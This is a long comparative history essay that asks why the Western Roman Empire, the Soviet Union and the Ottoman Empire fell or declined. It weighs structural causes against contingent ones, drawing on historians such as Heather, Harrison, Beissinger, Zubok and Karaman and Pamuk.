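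North Africa mattered most because it was rich, helped to feed Rome, and had been protected by the sea from the armies that plundered Gaul and Spain. The Vandals kept the best of it after 439 and returned some poorer provinces by treaty. In 445 the government cut taxes in two of these, Numidia and Mauretania Sitifensis, to an eighth of their former level. Heather put the lost revenue at about 106,000 gold coins a year, enough to pay for nearly 18,000 infantrymen at roughly six coins each. The richer land around Carthage now paid the emperor nothing. At about the same time, the government admitted that it could not supply even its existing troops and introduced a sales tax of around 4 per cent.

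The loss did not end the Western Empire at once. Halsall points out that Aetius was campaigning successfully in Gaul in the 440s and that recovering the Rhine frontier did not look impossible before Attila's invasion. But by then Aetius relied heavily on Goths and other allies, who had their own aims.

### Four chances to end differently

Stilicho was executed in 408 after a palace intrigue that could easily have failed. He was planning to send Alaric against the usurper in Gaul when a rival at court turned Honorius and part of the army against him. Roman troops then massacred the families of Gothic recruits in Italy, and many of the recruits joined Alaric. If Stilicho had survived, Italy might well have escaped the sack of Rome and the tax losses that followed. But Honorius had already lost control of Britain and Gaul, and the Vandals had already crossed the Rhine. The general Constantius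 also repaired much of the damage within a decade, so Stilicho's death probably didn't determine whether the West survived.

A different outcome at Carthage would have changed much more. The Vandal king Geiseric took the city by surprise in 439, while Aetius was occupied in Gaul. The Vandals had reached Africa partly because Constantius had died suddenly in 421 and rival generals had spent years fighting for his position. In 441 a fleet from both halves of the empire gathered in Sicily to recover Carthage, but the East recalled its troops when the Huns attacked the Balkans. With African revenue, Aetius could have paid for a larger Roman army and depended less on his allies. The Goths would still have held Aquitaine, and generals would still have fought for control of the court, but the West could have survived several more defeats.

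The murders of Aetius in 454 and Valentinian III in 455 ended both the dynasty and the alliance with the Vandals, since Valentinian had betrothed his daughter to Geiseric's son. Nine emperors followed in 21 years, with vacancies totaling more than three years. Had both men lived, Rome would probably have avoided the Vandal sack of 455. But Valentinian had no sons, so the West would eventually have faced a disputed succession, and it still lacked the money to recover Africa. Stilicho, like Aetius, had dominated an emperor who inherited as a child, and had died when that emperor's court turned on him. This suggests that although each killing was contingent, the arrangement that repeatedly led to them was structural.

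The last good chance to save the western empire came in 468, when the eastern emperor Leo sent about 1,100 ships against the Vandals, at a cost of more than 100,000 pounds of gold. His commander, Basiliscus, anchored near Carthage and granted Geiseric a five-day truce. The wind changed, and the Vandals sent burning ships into the fleet. The Romans could plausibly have won, since Justinian's general Belisarius conquered the Vandals in 533–534 with only about 15,000 soldiers. In Börm's view, the western government could not recover after the defeat, though Wijnendaele considers that debatable.

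Victory in 468 would have given Anthemius, the western emperor, new revenue and made him a more attractive ally for the nobles and armies of Gaul. It would not have protected him from Ricimer, the general who controlled the Italian army and helped to bring down three emperors. The two went to war in 472, and Anthemius was killed. Victory might have preserved a smaller empire in Italy, Africa and parts of Gaul and Spain for some decades, but it could hardly have restored the empire of 395.

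The West had good luck as well as the bad luck of four disasters in a row. Stilicho destroyed an invading army under the Gothic leader Radagaisus in 406, and Attila died in 453, a year after ravaging Italy. A richer state could have survived some of the bad luck, as Rome survived the crises of the third century. By 468 the West had no hope of recovering without the Eastern Empire's fleet.

### Why the East survived

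The East had much the same laws, taxes, bureaucracy and religion, and its emperors were no more impressive. Arcadius was as ineffective as his brother Honorius, and Arcadius's son Theodosius II inherited the throne at seven.

Heather and Ward-Perkins both attribute the East's survival mainly to geography. Goths and Huns repeatedly ravaged the Balkans, but the straits and the walls of Constantinople kept them out of Asia Minor, Syria and Egypt, where most of the East's taxpayers lived. Persia, the East's most dangerous neighbour, fought only two short wars with it between 400 and 500. The East could therefore lose an army and pay for another. From 447 it also paid Attila 2,100 pounds of gold a year. In the West, an army that crossed the Rhine could march through Gaul and Spain and then cross by boat to Africa.

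Comparing the two halves of the empire doesn't show how much geography alone mattered, because the East was richer from the start. The two halves also affected each other. Theodosius's eastern army had inflicted heavy losses on western troops in 388 and 394, and Attila turned west after a new eastern emperor stopped paying him. In 488 the eastern emperor Zeno got rid of a troublesome Gothic army by sending it to conquer Italy. Their politics differed too. The eastern court broke the power of generals who had grown too powerful in 400 and 471, while Ricimer and his successors installed and deposed emperors in the West. With only two cases, historians can't separate the effect of the frontier from the effect of these struggles. The East's survival doesn't prove that child emperors and heavy taxes were harmless either, since they may have been dangerous only to a state that was already vulnerable.

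The Eastern Empire later survived the loss of Syria and Egypt, so losing rich provinces does not always destroy an empire. But the East still had Asia Minor and one recognised emperor, while the West after 455 had no comparable refuge and could rarely agree on who should rule.

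## Did the Soviet Union collapse because of its system or its leaders?

The Soviet Union broke up far faster than the Western Roman Empire, and without an invasion. In 1985 it was a nuclear superpower, and its Communist Party had ruled for more than sixty years. By the end of 1991 it had become fifteen countries. People who disagree about whether its system or its leaders brought it down are often answering different questions: why the economy slowed, why the leadership began radical reforms, and why the state dissolved.

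### Why growth slowed

The economic historian Mark Harrison (2002) reports in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* that Soviet output per head rose fivefold between 1928 and 1987. The country was slowly catching up with the richest economies until its growth slowed sharply in the mid-1970s, after which it fell further behind them. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1995) found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after adjusting for investment and education.

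They argued that Soviet factories were bad at using machines in place of workers. Suppose the number of workers stays the same while the state keeps doubling the stock of machines. If machines can easily replace workers, each doubling might raise output by 41 per cent. If most machines need a worker to run them, the first doubling might add 33 per cent, the next 20 and the third only 11. Japan and South Korea also grew by investing heavily, but their returns fell more slowly.

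This explanation is less well established than the slowdown itself. In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Beare found an error in the statistical work behind it and reported that correcting the error changed the results substantially. The economic historian Robert Allen gave more weight to bad decisions in *The Rise and Decline of the Soviet Economy* (2001). He argued that industry had absorbed the countryside's spare labour by about 1970, and that planners then wasted investment on re-equipping old factories and opening up Siberia.

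Defence spending seems to have mattered less than many people assume. Easterly and Fischer found that it contributed only modestly to the economic slowdown, and Harrison points out that the arms industry was a source of growth. But the industry also took many of the most talented people. The political scientist Archie Brown writes in Rorotoko's *The Human Factor* (2021) that Soviet technology outside the military sector lagged behind the West's, and that the country was not keeping up with the newly industrialising economies of Asia.

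The slowdown was therefore largely structural, and most leaders who kept central planning would have faced it. But slow growth rarely destroys a state. Harrison estimates that the Soviet economy began and ended at about the world average for productivity and welfare.

### Grain and oil

Yegor Gaidar, an economist who became Russia's acting prime minister after the collapse, thought the economy was in much more immediate danger. His book *The Soviet Collapse* traces the trouble to 1929, when Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms and ruined their productivity. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, the grain the state obtained from its farms stayed at about 65 million tons a year, while the cities gained 80 million people. In 1963 the state spent a third of its gold reserves on 12 million tons of foreign grain.

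Oil from western Siberia later paid for food imports. In September 1985, Saudi Arabia announced that it would stop restricting its output to support the oil price. The price collapsed, and by Gaidar's estimate the Soviet Union lost about $20 billion a year. It could have charged its allies in eastern Europe the full price for oil, cut food imports or cut the armed forces, but its leaders considered all three too dangerous and borrowed abroad instead. In 1989 they tried to assemble 300 banks for a large loan, and only five agreed to take part. Western governments were the only lenders left, and Gaidar argues that Moscow could not send tanks into Poland or the Baltic republics while asking those governments for $100 billion.

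Gaidar shows why Soviet leaders had so few options by 1989, but his claim that the shortage of money destroyed the state is less convincing. City Journal objects that he treats only economic forces as causes. In *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*, the political scientist Mark Beissinger (2023) cites a study of 69 countries between 1900 and 2011, which found that debt crises and runaway inflation were common but led to a coup attempt or mass revolt in less than 7 per cent of cases. Gaidar also had a personal stake in the argument, because many Russians believed that reformers like him had wrecked a healthy economy.

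### Randall Collins's forecast

Around 1980 the American sociologist Randall Collins predicted, from structural conditions alone, that the Soviet Union would break up in the next 30 to 50 years. According to Tsirel (2017) in *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, Collins reasoned that a state on the edge of a region has few enemies to guard against, but the Soviet Union had expanded until it had lost that advantage and could not protect its enormous border.

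Collins deserves credit for making this forecast when many Americans feared they were losing the Cold War. But the collapse came after 11 years, about two decades before the period he named. It also came without the military defeat that a theory about borders would suggest, though holding down eastern Europe was certainly a burden. One successful forecast is weak support for a theory in any case. At the rate of collapse Arbesman found for ancient empires, any empire would have about a one in five chance of falling within 50 years. Sanderson (1995), a fellow sociologist who confirmed that Collins had made the forecast in advance, thought it might have been "a piece of luck".

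### Three funerals

Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union from 1964 until he died in November 1982, aged 75. His successor, Yuri Andropov, died 15 months later at 69, and Konstantin Chernenko died 13 months after that at 73. By the early 1980s the average age of the Politburo, the party's top committee, was about 70.

The general secretary had no fixed term, and Brezhnev had made officials' jobs much safer than they had been under Stalin or Khrushchev, so the same men stayed in office into old age. This explains why the leaders were old, but not why two of them died so soon after taking office. If 7 per cent of men aged about 70 die each year, the chance of one new leader dying within 15 months and the next within 13 is about 1 in 150.

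Andropov and Chernenko were both already ill when they were chosen, which made their deaths much less surprising. Andropov had failing kidneys and Chernenko had emphysema. The few elderly colleagues who chose them could expect a sick man of their own generation to leave them in their posts. This motive fits Chernenko better than Andropov, who began dismissing officials and punishing absent workers. The dates of the deaths were accidents, but a system that let old men choose one another, with no retirement age, was likely to produce several deaths in office close together.

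After Chernenko, the Politburo chose its youngest member, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. According to an essay in Baltic Worlds, the Politburo met on the evening of Chernenko's death and put Gorbachev in charge of the funeral, which in effect settled the succession. The essay calls it a myth that his colleagues chose him because he was a reformer. It also finds that the economy was stagnating in 1985 but not in crisis.

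Some economic reform was likely by then under almost any healthy leader. Soviet leaders had known for about fifteen years that they needed it, according to IntelliNews' *Death of the Soviet Union*, and Andropov had made a start. Competitive elections and a free press were much less likely. The old Politburo's failings help explain why the younger Gorbachev took over, but not what he believed.

### Gorbachev's decisions

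Gorbachev called his programme perestroika, or restructuring, and from late 1986 he combined it with glasnost, or openness, which loosened censorship. His industrial reform of 1987 reduced the compulsory targets for state enterprises and let them keep more of their profits. But the state still fixed most prices, and enterprises could do well by raising wages without producing much more. Pay rose by 2.9 per cent in 1985 and by 9.4 per cent in 1989. The budget deficit grew from 4.6 per cent of state spending to 18.6 per cent over the same period, partly because of falling oil prices. The government covered most of the deficit by creating money. Shoppers had more roubles and little more to buy, so queues lengthened.

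Gorbachev then took power away from the party. In March 1989 voters chose members of a new Congress of People's Deputies, many in contested elections. The historian Vladislav Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) cites a KGB estimate that 60 to 70 per cent of the party's top elite doubted where perestroika was going. Gorbachev persuaded about a hundred very old members of the Central Committee, the body that could dismiss him, to retire. Zubok also writes that Gorbachev never invited economists to explain what was happening to the budget.

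Gorbachev's reluctance to use force mattered just as much. In 1981 the Polish government crushed the independent trade union Solidarity, with Soviet encouragement. When Solidarity won an election in 1989, Gorbachev let the result stand. Brookings' *Would the Soviet Union have collapsed without Mikhail Gorbachev?* describes how this encouraged Hungarians and East Germans to break away the same year.

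Brown, Zubok and the historian Stephen Kotkin all think that the Soviet Union could have continued for years after 1985 if its leaders had left the system alone. Kotkin described it as "lethargically stable", a phrase quoted in American Affairs' *Lessons of the Fall*. They disagree about what reform could have achieved:

- **Brown** thinks that Gorbachev deliberately replaced the communist system and largely succeeded. In Brown's *The Soviet Union*, communism had ended by 1989–90, and the end of the state in December 1991 was a separate event. Brown (2021), in *Mikhail Gorbachev*, calls him a "transformational" leader, meaning one who plays a decisive part in changing a whole system.
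- **Kotkin** argued in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that Gorbachev's generation sincerely believed in a humane socialism. In trying to create it they disabled the party, which was the only thing that held the union together.
- **Zubok** thinks that a more capable leader could have reformed the economy and kept the state. He blames Gorbachev's economic policies and his dismantling of the party apparatus. His verdict, which The Irish Times quotes, is that the country fell victim to "a perfect storm and a hapless captain".

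These views lead to different results on the counterfactual test. If Brown is right, another leader would probably not have attempted such a transformation. If Kotkin is right, one who did would have failed in much the same way. Zubok's account implies that a better politician could have succeeded.

Brown argues convincingly against the view that American military pressure forced Gorbachev to change course. The United States had been much further ahead in nuclear weapons in earlier decades, when Soviet leaders felt no need to do so. The budget deficit supports Zubok's criticism of economic policy, but it does not show that a better policy was available, because ending central planning was painful everywhere.

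### When the state stopped punishing

Harrison explains why an economy that had grown for decades could collapse so suddenly. He treats the command economy as a game between a dictator and the people who produce things. The dictator can pay inspectors to monitor output, reward those who work hard and punish those who don't. Leaving aside how much each side values the future, the system works if the dictator can find a reward *r* such that:

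*e* − *p* ≤ *r* ≤ *f* + *s* − *m*

Here *e* is the burden of hard work on the worker, and *p* is the punishment for shirking. The state gains *f* from the extra work and *s* from preventing theft through monitoring, and it spends *m* on the monitoring.

Suppose workers would need a reward of 10 units to work hard if shirking went unpunished. If shirking brings a punishment equivalent to losing 6 units, a reward of 4 is enough. If the extra work and prevented theft are worth 14 to the state and monitoring costs 7, the state can pay up to 7, so the system is stable. If workers then stop believing in the punishment, the reward has to rise to 10, which the state can't afford, and output falls even though the factories and workers are the same.

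Harrison thinks this happened in 1989. That summer, coal miners went on strike in Ukraine, Siberia and Kazakhstan, and the government made concessions rather than follow the Soviet tradition of repression. Output per head still grew slightly in 1989, but real incomes then fell by a third in four years.

The argument also includes structural causes. As workers became more skilled, the state lost more by sending them to labour camps. As products became more varied, it had to spend more on checking them. Party members did much of this checking, and their share of the adult population rose from less than 1 per cent in the early 1920s to 9 per cent in the late 1980s. Harrison argues that by the 1980s the state was relying on a reputation for brutality that it no longer had the resources to defend. He thinks the system would have failed eventually, though perhaps much later.

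The timing fits Harrison's theory well, but it also fits others. In 1990 the republics were defying Moscow and eastern Europe had just left the Soviet bloc, which disrupted trade. Harrison answers that the smaller republics, which depended most on trade, did not clearly suffer more than Russia. Nobody has measured directly whether workers elsewhere put in less effort because the miners had escaped punishment.

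### How protest spread

An economic collapse also doesn't explain why the country split along the borders of its republics. The Soviet Union was a federation of fifteen republics, each named after a nationality and each with its own government, and its constitution gave every one of them the right to secede. The republics could not use this right in practice while the party controlled them all. Once voters could choose the republics' leaders, those leaders already had parliaments, borders and a legal claim to independence.

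Beissinger (2009), in *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism*, traces how protest spread between the Soviet republics. The first major protest came in February 1988, more than a year after glasnost began, when up to a million Armenians demonstrated in Yerevan over the disputed region of Karabakh. By June, dissidents from Ukraine, the Caucasus and the Baltic republics had formed a joint committee. Baltic activists deliberately spread their methods because a government facing many revolts would find it harder to crush theirs. In April 1989, soldiers violently broke up a demonstration in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia. The outcry destroyed the Communist Party's authority there and made Soviet leaders doubt that the army could contain such protests.

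That autumn the communist governments of eastern Europe fell. Beissinger argues that revolts inside the Soviet Union had encouraged the east Europeans, whose success then inspired Ukrainians and others. By the end of 1990 every Soviet republic had declared itself sovereign.

Beissinger's counts of demonstrations suggest that national feeling moved people more than the desire for democracy did. Protests with nationalist but no democratic demands were almost three times as frequent as those with democratic but no nationalist demands, and they drew ten times as many participants. Nationalism also helps explain which communist governments survived. China, Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia, North Korea and Cuba had not opened up politically as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev. They were also outside Moscow's system of control, did not organise their minorities into republics, and could present themselves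 as defenders of the nation.

Zubok ranks personalities and economic mistakes above nationalism as causes of the Soviet collapse. Beissinger replies that this leaves out the crowds that limited what Gorbachev could do, and that economic reform would not have satisfied people who wanted their own state. He agrees with Zubok that the collapse was not inevitable from the start. In his view, repression could easily have stopped the protests in 1988 or early 1989, but stopping them after the republics' elections in 1990 would have taken violence on a scale that few Soviet officials were willing to consider.

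### Yeltsin and the August coup

Russia, which had dominated the union, did more than any other republic to end it. In June 1990 its parliament, led by Boris Yeltsin, declared sovereignty by 907 votes to 13. Gorbachev had removed Yeltsin as Moscow party leader three years earlier. Liberals wanted to escape the party, nationalists thought Russia was subsidising the other republics, and Yeltsin wanted Gorbachev's power. In Zubok's account, as described in LSE's *Book Review* (2022), Yeltsin saw the changes coming and positioned himself to benefit from them.

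In August 1991 the head of the KGB, the defence minister and other hardliners detained Gorbachev at his holiday home to stop him signing a treaty that would have created a looser union. Yeltsin led the resistance in Moscow, and the coup failed within three days. The plotters had hesitated to shoot, and Gaidar adds that they did not know where to get grain or loans. On 1 December, 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence. A week later, Yeltsin and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

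Beissinger thinks nobody could have put the union back together by early 1991. This is convincing for the Baltic republics, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova, which were openly preparing to leave, but less certain for the other nine. Without the coup, some of those nine would probably have signed the treaty, and a weak union might have lasted a few more years. The coup and the rivalry between Gorbachev and Yeltsin therefore help to explain the complete break-up in December 1991, while the federal structure explains why there were fifteen successor states with borders already drawn.

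### If Andropov had lived

According to History Today's *Could the Soviet Union Have Survived?*, Rodric Braithwaite, Britain's ambassador in Moscow from 1988 to 1991, thinks no one has suggested a convincing alternative to the collapse. But the economist Vladimir Kontorovich, whom Harrison quotes, believed that if Andropov had lived for another ten years, "the Soviet system might still be with us".

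Andropov's campaign for discipline in 1983 improved output for a few years. It would not have ended the slowdown, and he would have faced the same fall in oil prices. Beissinger finds little evidence that his plans to modernise the economy could have saved the country. But under Andropov, the Soviet Union would not have needed an economic revival to survive into 1992. He had run the KGB for fifteen years, and he would hardly have allowed a free press or contested elections. Without them, protest could not have spread as it did.

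Gaidar thought that cutting food imports by $20 billion would have ended the Soviet system within a month. That seems too pessimistic, since Cuba and North Korea survived terrible shortages in the 1990s. The Soviet state would therefore probably have lasted past 1991 under a healthy Andropov. Later events are much harder to guess. Gorbachev was Andropov's protégé and might simply have taken over in 1992, inheriting larger debts and older factories.

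### If the Soviet Union had followed China

From 1978, China's leaders freed much of the economy while the party kept its monopoly on power. Gaidar thinks the Soviet Union had a similar opportunity in the late 1920s, when some of its leaders wanted to keep private farming and markets while the party stayed in power. Its income per head and the share of its people living in towns were then similar to China's in 1980. Stalin chose collectivisation instead. Siegelbaum (2024), in *Soviet Inflection Points*, counts 1929 as one of three tipping points in Soviet history.

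By 1985 the Soviet Union would have found the economic half of the Chinese model much harder to copy. Beissinger points out that about 80 per cent of Chinese people lived in the countryside and still knew how to run family farms. The Cultural Revolution had weakened the officials who might have obstructed reform, and foreign investors wanted cheap labour. The Soviet Union had none of these advantages. Most of its people already worked for the state in towns, often in factories that could not have survived without subsidies.

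The political half of China's approach did not depend on peasants or foreign investors. A Soviet leader could have refused contested elections and sent in troops early, as the Chinese government did in Beijing in June 1989. That would probably have kept the union together for some time, but the Soviet government would have had to suppress many more nationalities than China's did. Han Chinese made up more than 90 per cent of China's population, while Russians were only about half of the Soviet Union's.

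## Was the Ottoman Empire really in decline?

Specialists now largely reject the idea that the Ottoman Empire declined for more than 350 years, though it clearly did fall behind its rivals at some point. Most historians accepted the long decline until the 1970s. The empire began around 1300 as a small principality in north-west Anatolia and captured Constantinople in 1453. Under Süleyman I, who reigned from 1520 to 1566, it stretched from Hungary to Yemen and along most of the North African coast. In the older account, the decline began around the time he died and lasted until Turkish nationalists abolished the sultanate in 1922.

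### The decline thesis

The historian Bernard Lewis gave the best-known account of Ottoman decline in his 1958 paper *Some Reflections on the Decline of the Ottoman Empire*. He grouped the causes under government, economic and social life, and moral, cultural and intellectual change. In his account, ten able sultans were followed by a long series of incompetent ones who had grown up shut inside the palace and knew nothing of government. Corruption spread from the court to the bureaucracy and the army. Inflation ruined the coinage, European ships diverted the spice trade around Africa, and the Ottomans refused to learn from Europe. Lewis concluded that by its end the empire was still, or was once again, a medieval state, which could not survive in the modern world.

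Ottoman writers had described a decline long before Lewis. From the late sixteenth century, officials wrote treatises advising the sultan on how to restore good order. Koçi Bey, who presented one to Murad IV in about 1630, complained that sultans had withdrawn from government, that favourites sold offices, and that unqualified outsiders had entered the army. Some Ottoman writers also borrowed Ibn Khaldun's idea that dynasties grow old. In the nineteenth century the Austrian historian Joseph von Hammer-Purgstall, who read Ottoman Turkish, adopted the advice writers' views. Elibol's *The End of Ottoman Regression Paradigm* traces the idea of decline from the Ottoman writers to later Eurocentric scholars, so Lewis's account does not independently confirm Koçi Bey's.

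The advice writers also had reasons to exaggerate. The historian Douglas Howard pointed out that they were following the conventions of a literary genre and often defending their own positions. Mustafa Âli, one of the most influential, was bitter about missed promotions. *The Question of Ottoman Decline* (Kafadar 1999) also warns against reading such works as plain descriptions of the empire. Complaints about the times were already common under Süleyman, whose reign was the supposed golden age. The poet Veysî, writing under Ahmed I in the early seventeenth century, imagined the sultan telling Alexander the Great about the abuses in his government and Alexander replying that there have been abuses since the world began.

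Koçi Bey's complaint was self-interested, but he was right that the old cavalry was shrinking and that new men were joining the paid infantry. These changes were largely a response to gunpowder, though he mistook them for corruption.

### A different kind of state

Under Süleyman, most cavalrymen collected the taxes of villages assigned to them instead of receiving a salary, and they came to war with their own horses and followers. This arrangement, called the *tımar* system, saved the government from moving large sums of money around the empire. In the late sixteenth century, the Habsburgs, who ruled Austria, brought large numbers of infantry with firearms to the battlefield. The Ottomans needed more infantry of their own, who expected to be paid in cash. The government gradually replaced the tımars with tax farming, which brought in cash.

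Linda Darling's *Revenue-Raising and Legitimacy* (1996) used the tax records of 1560–1660 to show how officials managed this change. Darling found that the bureaucracy was growing, and that it kept different records because it now had to raise cash instead of dividing villages among cavalrymen. Older historians had blamed a decaying bureaucracy for what they saw as worse land surveys. The budget deficits of the seventeenth century also ended, which is hard to explain if they were symptoms of a permanent decline. By the 1690s, infantry made up 50 to 60 per cent of the Ottoman army, about the same as in the Habsburg army.

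Baki Tezcan's *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010) interprets the change politically. According to the New York Public Library's summary, Tezcan accepts decline in some areas but sees a "proto-democratization" between about 1580 and 1826. Ottoman Encounters' *A Second Ottoman Empire* reports his argument that tax farming let anyone with enough capital buy a way into the ruling class. As more people gained a stake in the state, demand grew for laws that a sultan could not rewrite at will. Few of these people would count as democrats, since most had bought their influence or held it by force of arms. Tezcan's evidence shows that the sultan lost power, but a state does not necessarily become weaker when its dynasty loses power.

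The empire's wars are also hard to reconcile with a decline that started in 1566. The Ottomans retook Baghdad from Persia in 1638, completed the conquest of Crete in 1669 and besieged Vienna in 1683. They lost Hungary after that siege, but forced Peter the Great to make peace in 1711 and recovered Belgrade from Austria in 1739. Şevket Pamuk's *Institutional Change and the Longevity of the Ottoman Empire, 1500–1800* describes an economic recovery from the early eighteenth century to the 1770s. The Ottoman Empire survived the eighteenth century, during which the Safavid dynasty of Persia fell and the Mughal Empire broke up.

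The standard description is now crisis and adaptation. The textbook chapter *Ottoman Crisis and Adaptation, 1566-1768* credits a "dynamic and flexible" government with overcoming the period's problems. But every state that survives a crisis has adapted in some sense, and it may have adapted just well enough to survive while its rivals did much better.

### From killing princes to confining them

The sultans Lewis considered incompetent came to the throne under a new system of succession. Until the late sixteenth century, princes governed provinces, where they had their own households and troops. When a sultan died, and sometimes before, his sons competed for the throne. A law attributed to Mehmed II, the conqueror of Constantinople, allowed the winner to kill his brothers for the sake of public order. The old system produced sultans with some experience of government and war, but the princes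 fought one another in 1481–82, 1511–13 and 1559.

In 1595 Mehmed III had nineteen brothers killed, many of them children, which horrified people in the capital. His son Ahmed I was 13 and childless when he inherited the throne in 1603. If he had killed his one surviving brother, Mustafa, the dynasty would have depended on the life of a single boy. Ahmed spared him, and when Ahmed died in 1617 leaving only young sons, the court chose Mustafa. From then on the eldest available male of the dynasty usually inherited. The other princes lived under guard in the palace, in quarters later called the *kafes*, or cage, and were generally not allowed to father children.

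The two systems had very different results:

| | 1451–1617 | 1617–1808 |
|---|---|---|
| Reigns | 8 | 16 |
| Average reign | 21 years | 12 years |
| Reigns that ended in deposition | 1 | 9 |
| Wars between princes | 3 | 0 |

Confinement greatly reduced the crown prince problem, because an heir without a province could not raise an army. But it also made sultans easy to replace, since rebels could always find another prince in the palace. Nine of sixteen reigns ended in deposition, or 56 per cent, almost the same share that Kokkonen and Sundell found under seniority in Europe. The janissaries, the sultan's elite infantry, took part in most of these depositions. They killed Osman II in 1622 when they suspected he planned to replace them, and a provincial governor then rebelled for several years, claiming to avenge him. Even so, rebels who deposed a sultan always chose another member of his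 family to succeed him, and the empire did not break up.

The dynasty was less secure. Murad IV killed three of his brothers despite the new custom, and when he died in 1640 without a living son, his brother Ibrahim was the only male Ottoman left. If Ibrahim had died first, the empire would have had no obvious heir. Confinement also produced rulers with almost no experience. Süleyman II became sultan in 1687 after nearly forty years shut away, while his army was losing a war against Austria and its allies.

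The state could survive such sultans because other people governed for them. In *The Imperial Harem* (1993), Leslie Peirce reinterpreted the influence of royal women, which earlier historians had treated as a symptom of decay. Once princes stopped going out to the provinces, they and their mothers stayed in the capital, at the centre of power. A sultan's mother could act as regent when he was a child and hold the dynasty's supporters together. Turhan did so after her son, Mehmed IV, inherited the throne at six. In 1656 she helped to make Köprülü Mehmed grand vizier, or chief minister, with unusually wide powers, and he and his relatives ran the government until 1683. Their rule ended with a disaster at Vienna, so delegation did not guarantee good decisions, but it made the empire depend less on the sultan's ability, much as some European kingdoms came to depend less on their kings.

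### Drought and the Celali revolts

The worst Ottoman crisis of the period began in the Anatolian countryside with the Celali revolts, risings by bandits, unemployed soldiers and rebellious officials. *Celali rebellions*, an encyclopedia article, describes two phases, from 1596 to 1603 and from 1604 to 1610. Bandit groups had previously had hundreds of members, but now their leaders commanded armies.

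Sam White's *The Climate of Rebellion in the Early Modern Ottoman Empire* connects the revolts to the Little Ice Age, a period of colder and more erratic climate. Tree rings show that from 1591 to 1595 Ottoman lands suffered their longest drought in six centuries. White treats the drought as one of several causes. The population had grown rapidly during the sixteenth century, and land was running short. From 1593 the empire was at war with the Habsburgs, and the government kept taking grain and sheep from famished provinces to feed its army. Central Anatolia rebelled in 1596.

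White's argument is persuasive because the dates match closely, and chronicles, government orders and foreign reports confirm the famine. Population pressure is more controversial. According to *Celali rebellions*, Huri İslamoğlu-İnan and other historians doubt there was a population crisis. Without one, the drought and the demands of war could still explain the timing, but it would be harder to explain why the damage lasted so long.

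The revolts did not bring down the state. The government won over some rebel leaders with official posts, and after making peace with the Habsburgs in 1606 it sent an army to destroy most of the others. In the hazard equation, the drought was an unusually severe shock, the war made it more dangerous, and the government's ability to bargain and then fight enabled the state to survive.

White thinks the revisionists have understated both Süleyman's success and the crisis that followed. Parts of the empire may have lost half or more of their people in the early seventeenth century, and the core lands seem to have had fewer inhabitants in about 1830 than in about 1590. Like the revisionists, White rejects the old decline thesis, and he sees a modest revival in the eighteenth century. But he insists that the losses are something historians need to explain, "not just explain away". Calling what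 happened "adaptation" can obscure how much the survivors had lost.

### The money that reached the treasury

*Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914* (Karaman and Pamuk 2010) compares Ottoman revenue with that of rival states, using more than forty surviving Ottoman budgets from 1523 to 1788. It converts each year's revenue into silver so that debasing the coinage does not look like higher income. In the sixteenth century, the Ottoman central government took in more than any European state except France and Spain, but in the 1780s it took in only slightly more than it had in the 1560s.

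The Ottoman Empire's rivals had meanwhile grown far richer. Karaman and Pamuk (2011), in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, found that English central revenue rose more than 40-fold between the mid-sixteenth and late eighteenth centuries, and French revenue more than 12-fold. Austria's revenue rose 12-fold from the mid-seventeenth century.

Figures in silver exaggerate the gap, because revenue depends on more than a government's ability to collect taxes:

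revenue = population × real income per head × price level × share of income collected

If a rival's population and prices both double, real income per head stays the same, and the government raises its share of income from 4 to 8 per cent, its revenue in silver rises eightfold. But if soldiers and guns also cost twice as much, the government can buy only four times as many. By the late eighteenth century, prices measured in silver were about twice as high in north-western Europe as in the Ottoman Empire.

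Karaman and Pamuk measured government revenue per person in days of an unskilled worker's wages. In the early sixteenth century, most European governments collected no more than five days' wages per person a year. By the end of the eighteenth, many collected 10 to 15 and the Dutch Republic more than 20. Ottoman cash revenue never exceeded three days' wages before 1800. The total rarely passed four even when the value of troops from the provinces is included.

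These figures depend on uncertain population estimates. Karaman and Pamuk put the population at 21.3 million in 1600 and 20.2 million in 1650, a much smaller fall than White's account suggests. If the population was lower than they thought, revenue per person was higher, but the total revenue available for war would be the same.

The people who collected Ottoman taxes kept much of the money. The central treasury's share of the total tax burden fell from an estimated 46 per cent in 1527–28 to 25 per cent in 1661–62. In the eighteenth century, tax farmers, financiers and senior officials received about two-thirds of the revenue remaining after expenses. In England, the treasury received around 90 per cent of gross taxes.

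A reform at the end of the seventeenth century made this worse. The government began selling tax farms for life, in return for a large payment up front and smaller annual ones. This raised money quickly and was meant to encourage buyers to look after the taxpayers. But when the buyers died, the state often failed to regain control of the revenue. Provincial notables with armed followers could also resist the state's demands for a larger share.

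The most serious difficulty for the favourable view of Ottoman power-sharing is that the notables kept money that would have paid for a larger army, even though they helped to hold the provinces together, as revisionists emphasise. Karaman and Pamuk complain that recent historians have praised the state's alliance with the notables without fully counting its cost.

### The war of 1768–1774

The consequences became obvious when the Ottomans went to war with Russia in 1768. In the summer of 1770, the Russians destroyed an Ottoman fleet at Çeşme and defeated a much larger Ottoman army on the Danube. The peace of 1774 ended Ottoman authority over the Muslim Tatars of Crimea, and Russia annexed the peninsula in 1783.

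Karaman and Pamuk's figures for army sizes, in thousands of men, show how quickly the balance had changed:

| | 1550 | 1700 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire | 90 | 130 | 120 |
| Austria | 9 | 62 | 253 |
| Russia | no figure | 52 | 408 |

In 1700 the Ottoman army was larger than the Austrian and Russian armies combined. By 1780 those two armies together had more than five times as many soldiers as the Ottoman army.

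Military historians give other reasons for the defeat. Gábor Ágoston and Rhoads Murphey emphasise the difficulty of supplying armies on several fronts, and think the Ottomans' weapons were much closer to their rivals' than older historians believed. The empire had also been at peace in the west since 1740, so it missed what other armies learned in the Seven Years' War of 1756–63. That peace was partly luck. If the Ottomans had fought in the 1750s, they might have modernised sooner and lost less in 1774, but they still would not have had the money for an army the size of Russia's. Karaman and Pamuk also argue that poor discipline and equipment partly resulted from the shortage of money, since the government rarely paid the janissaries in full or on time.

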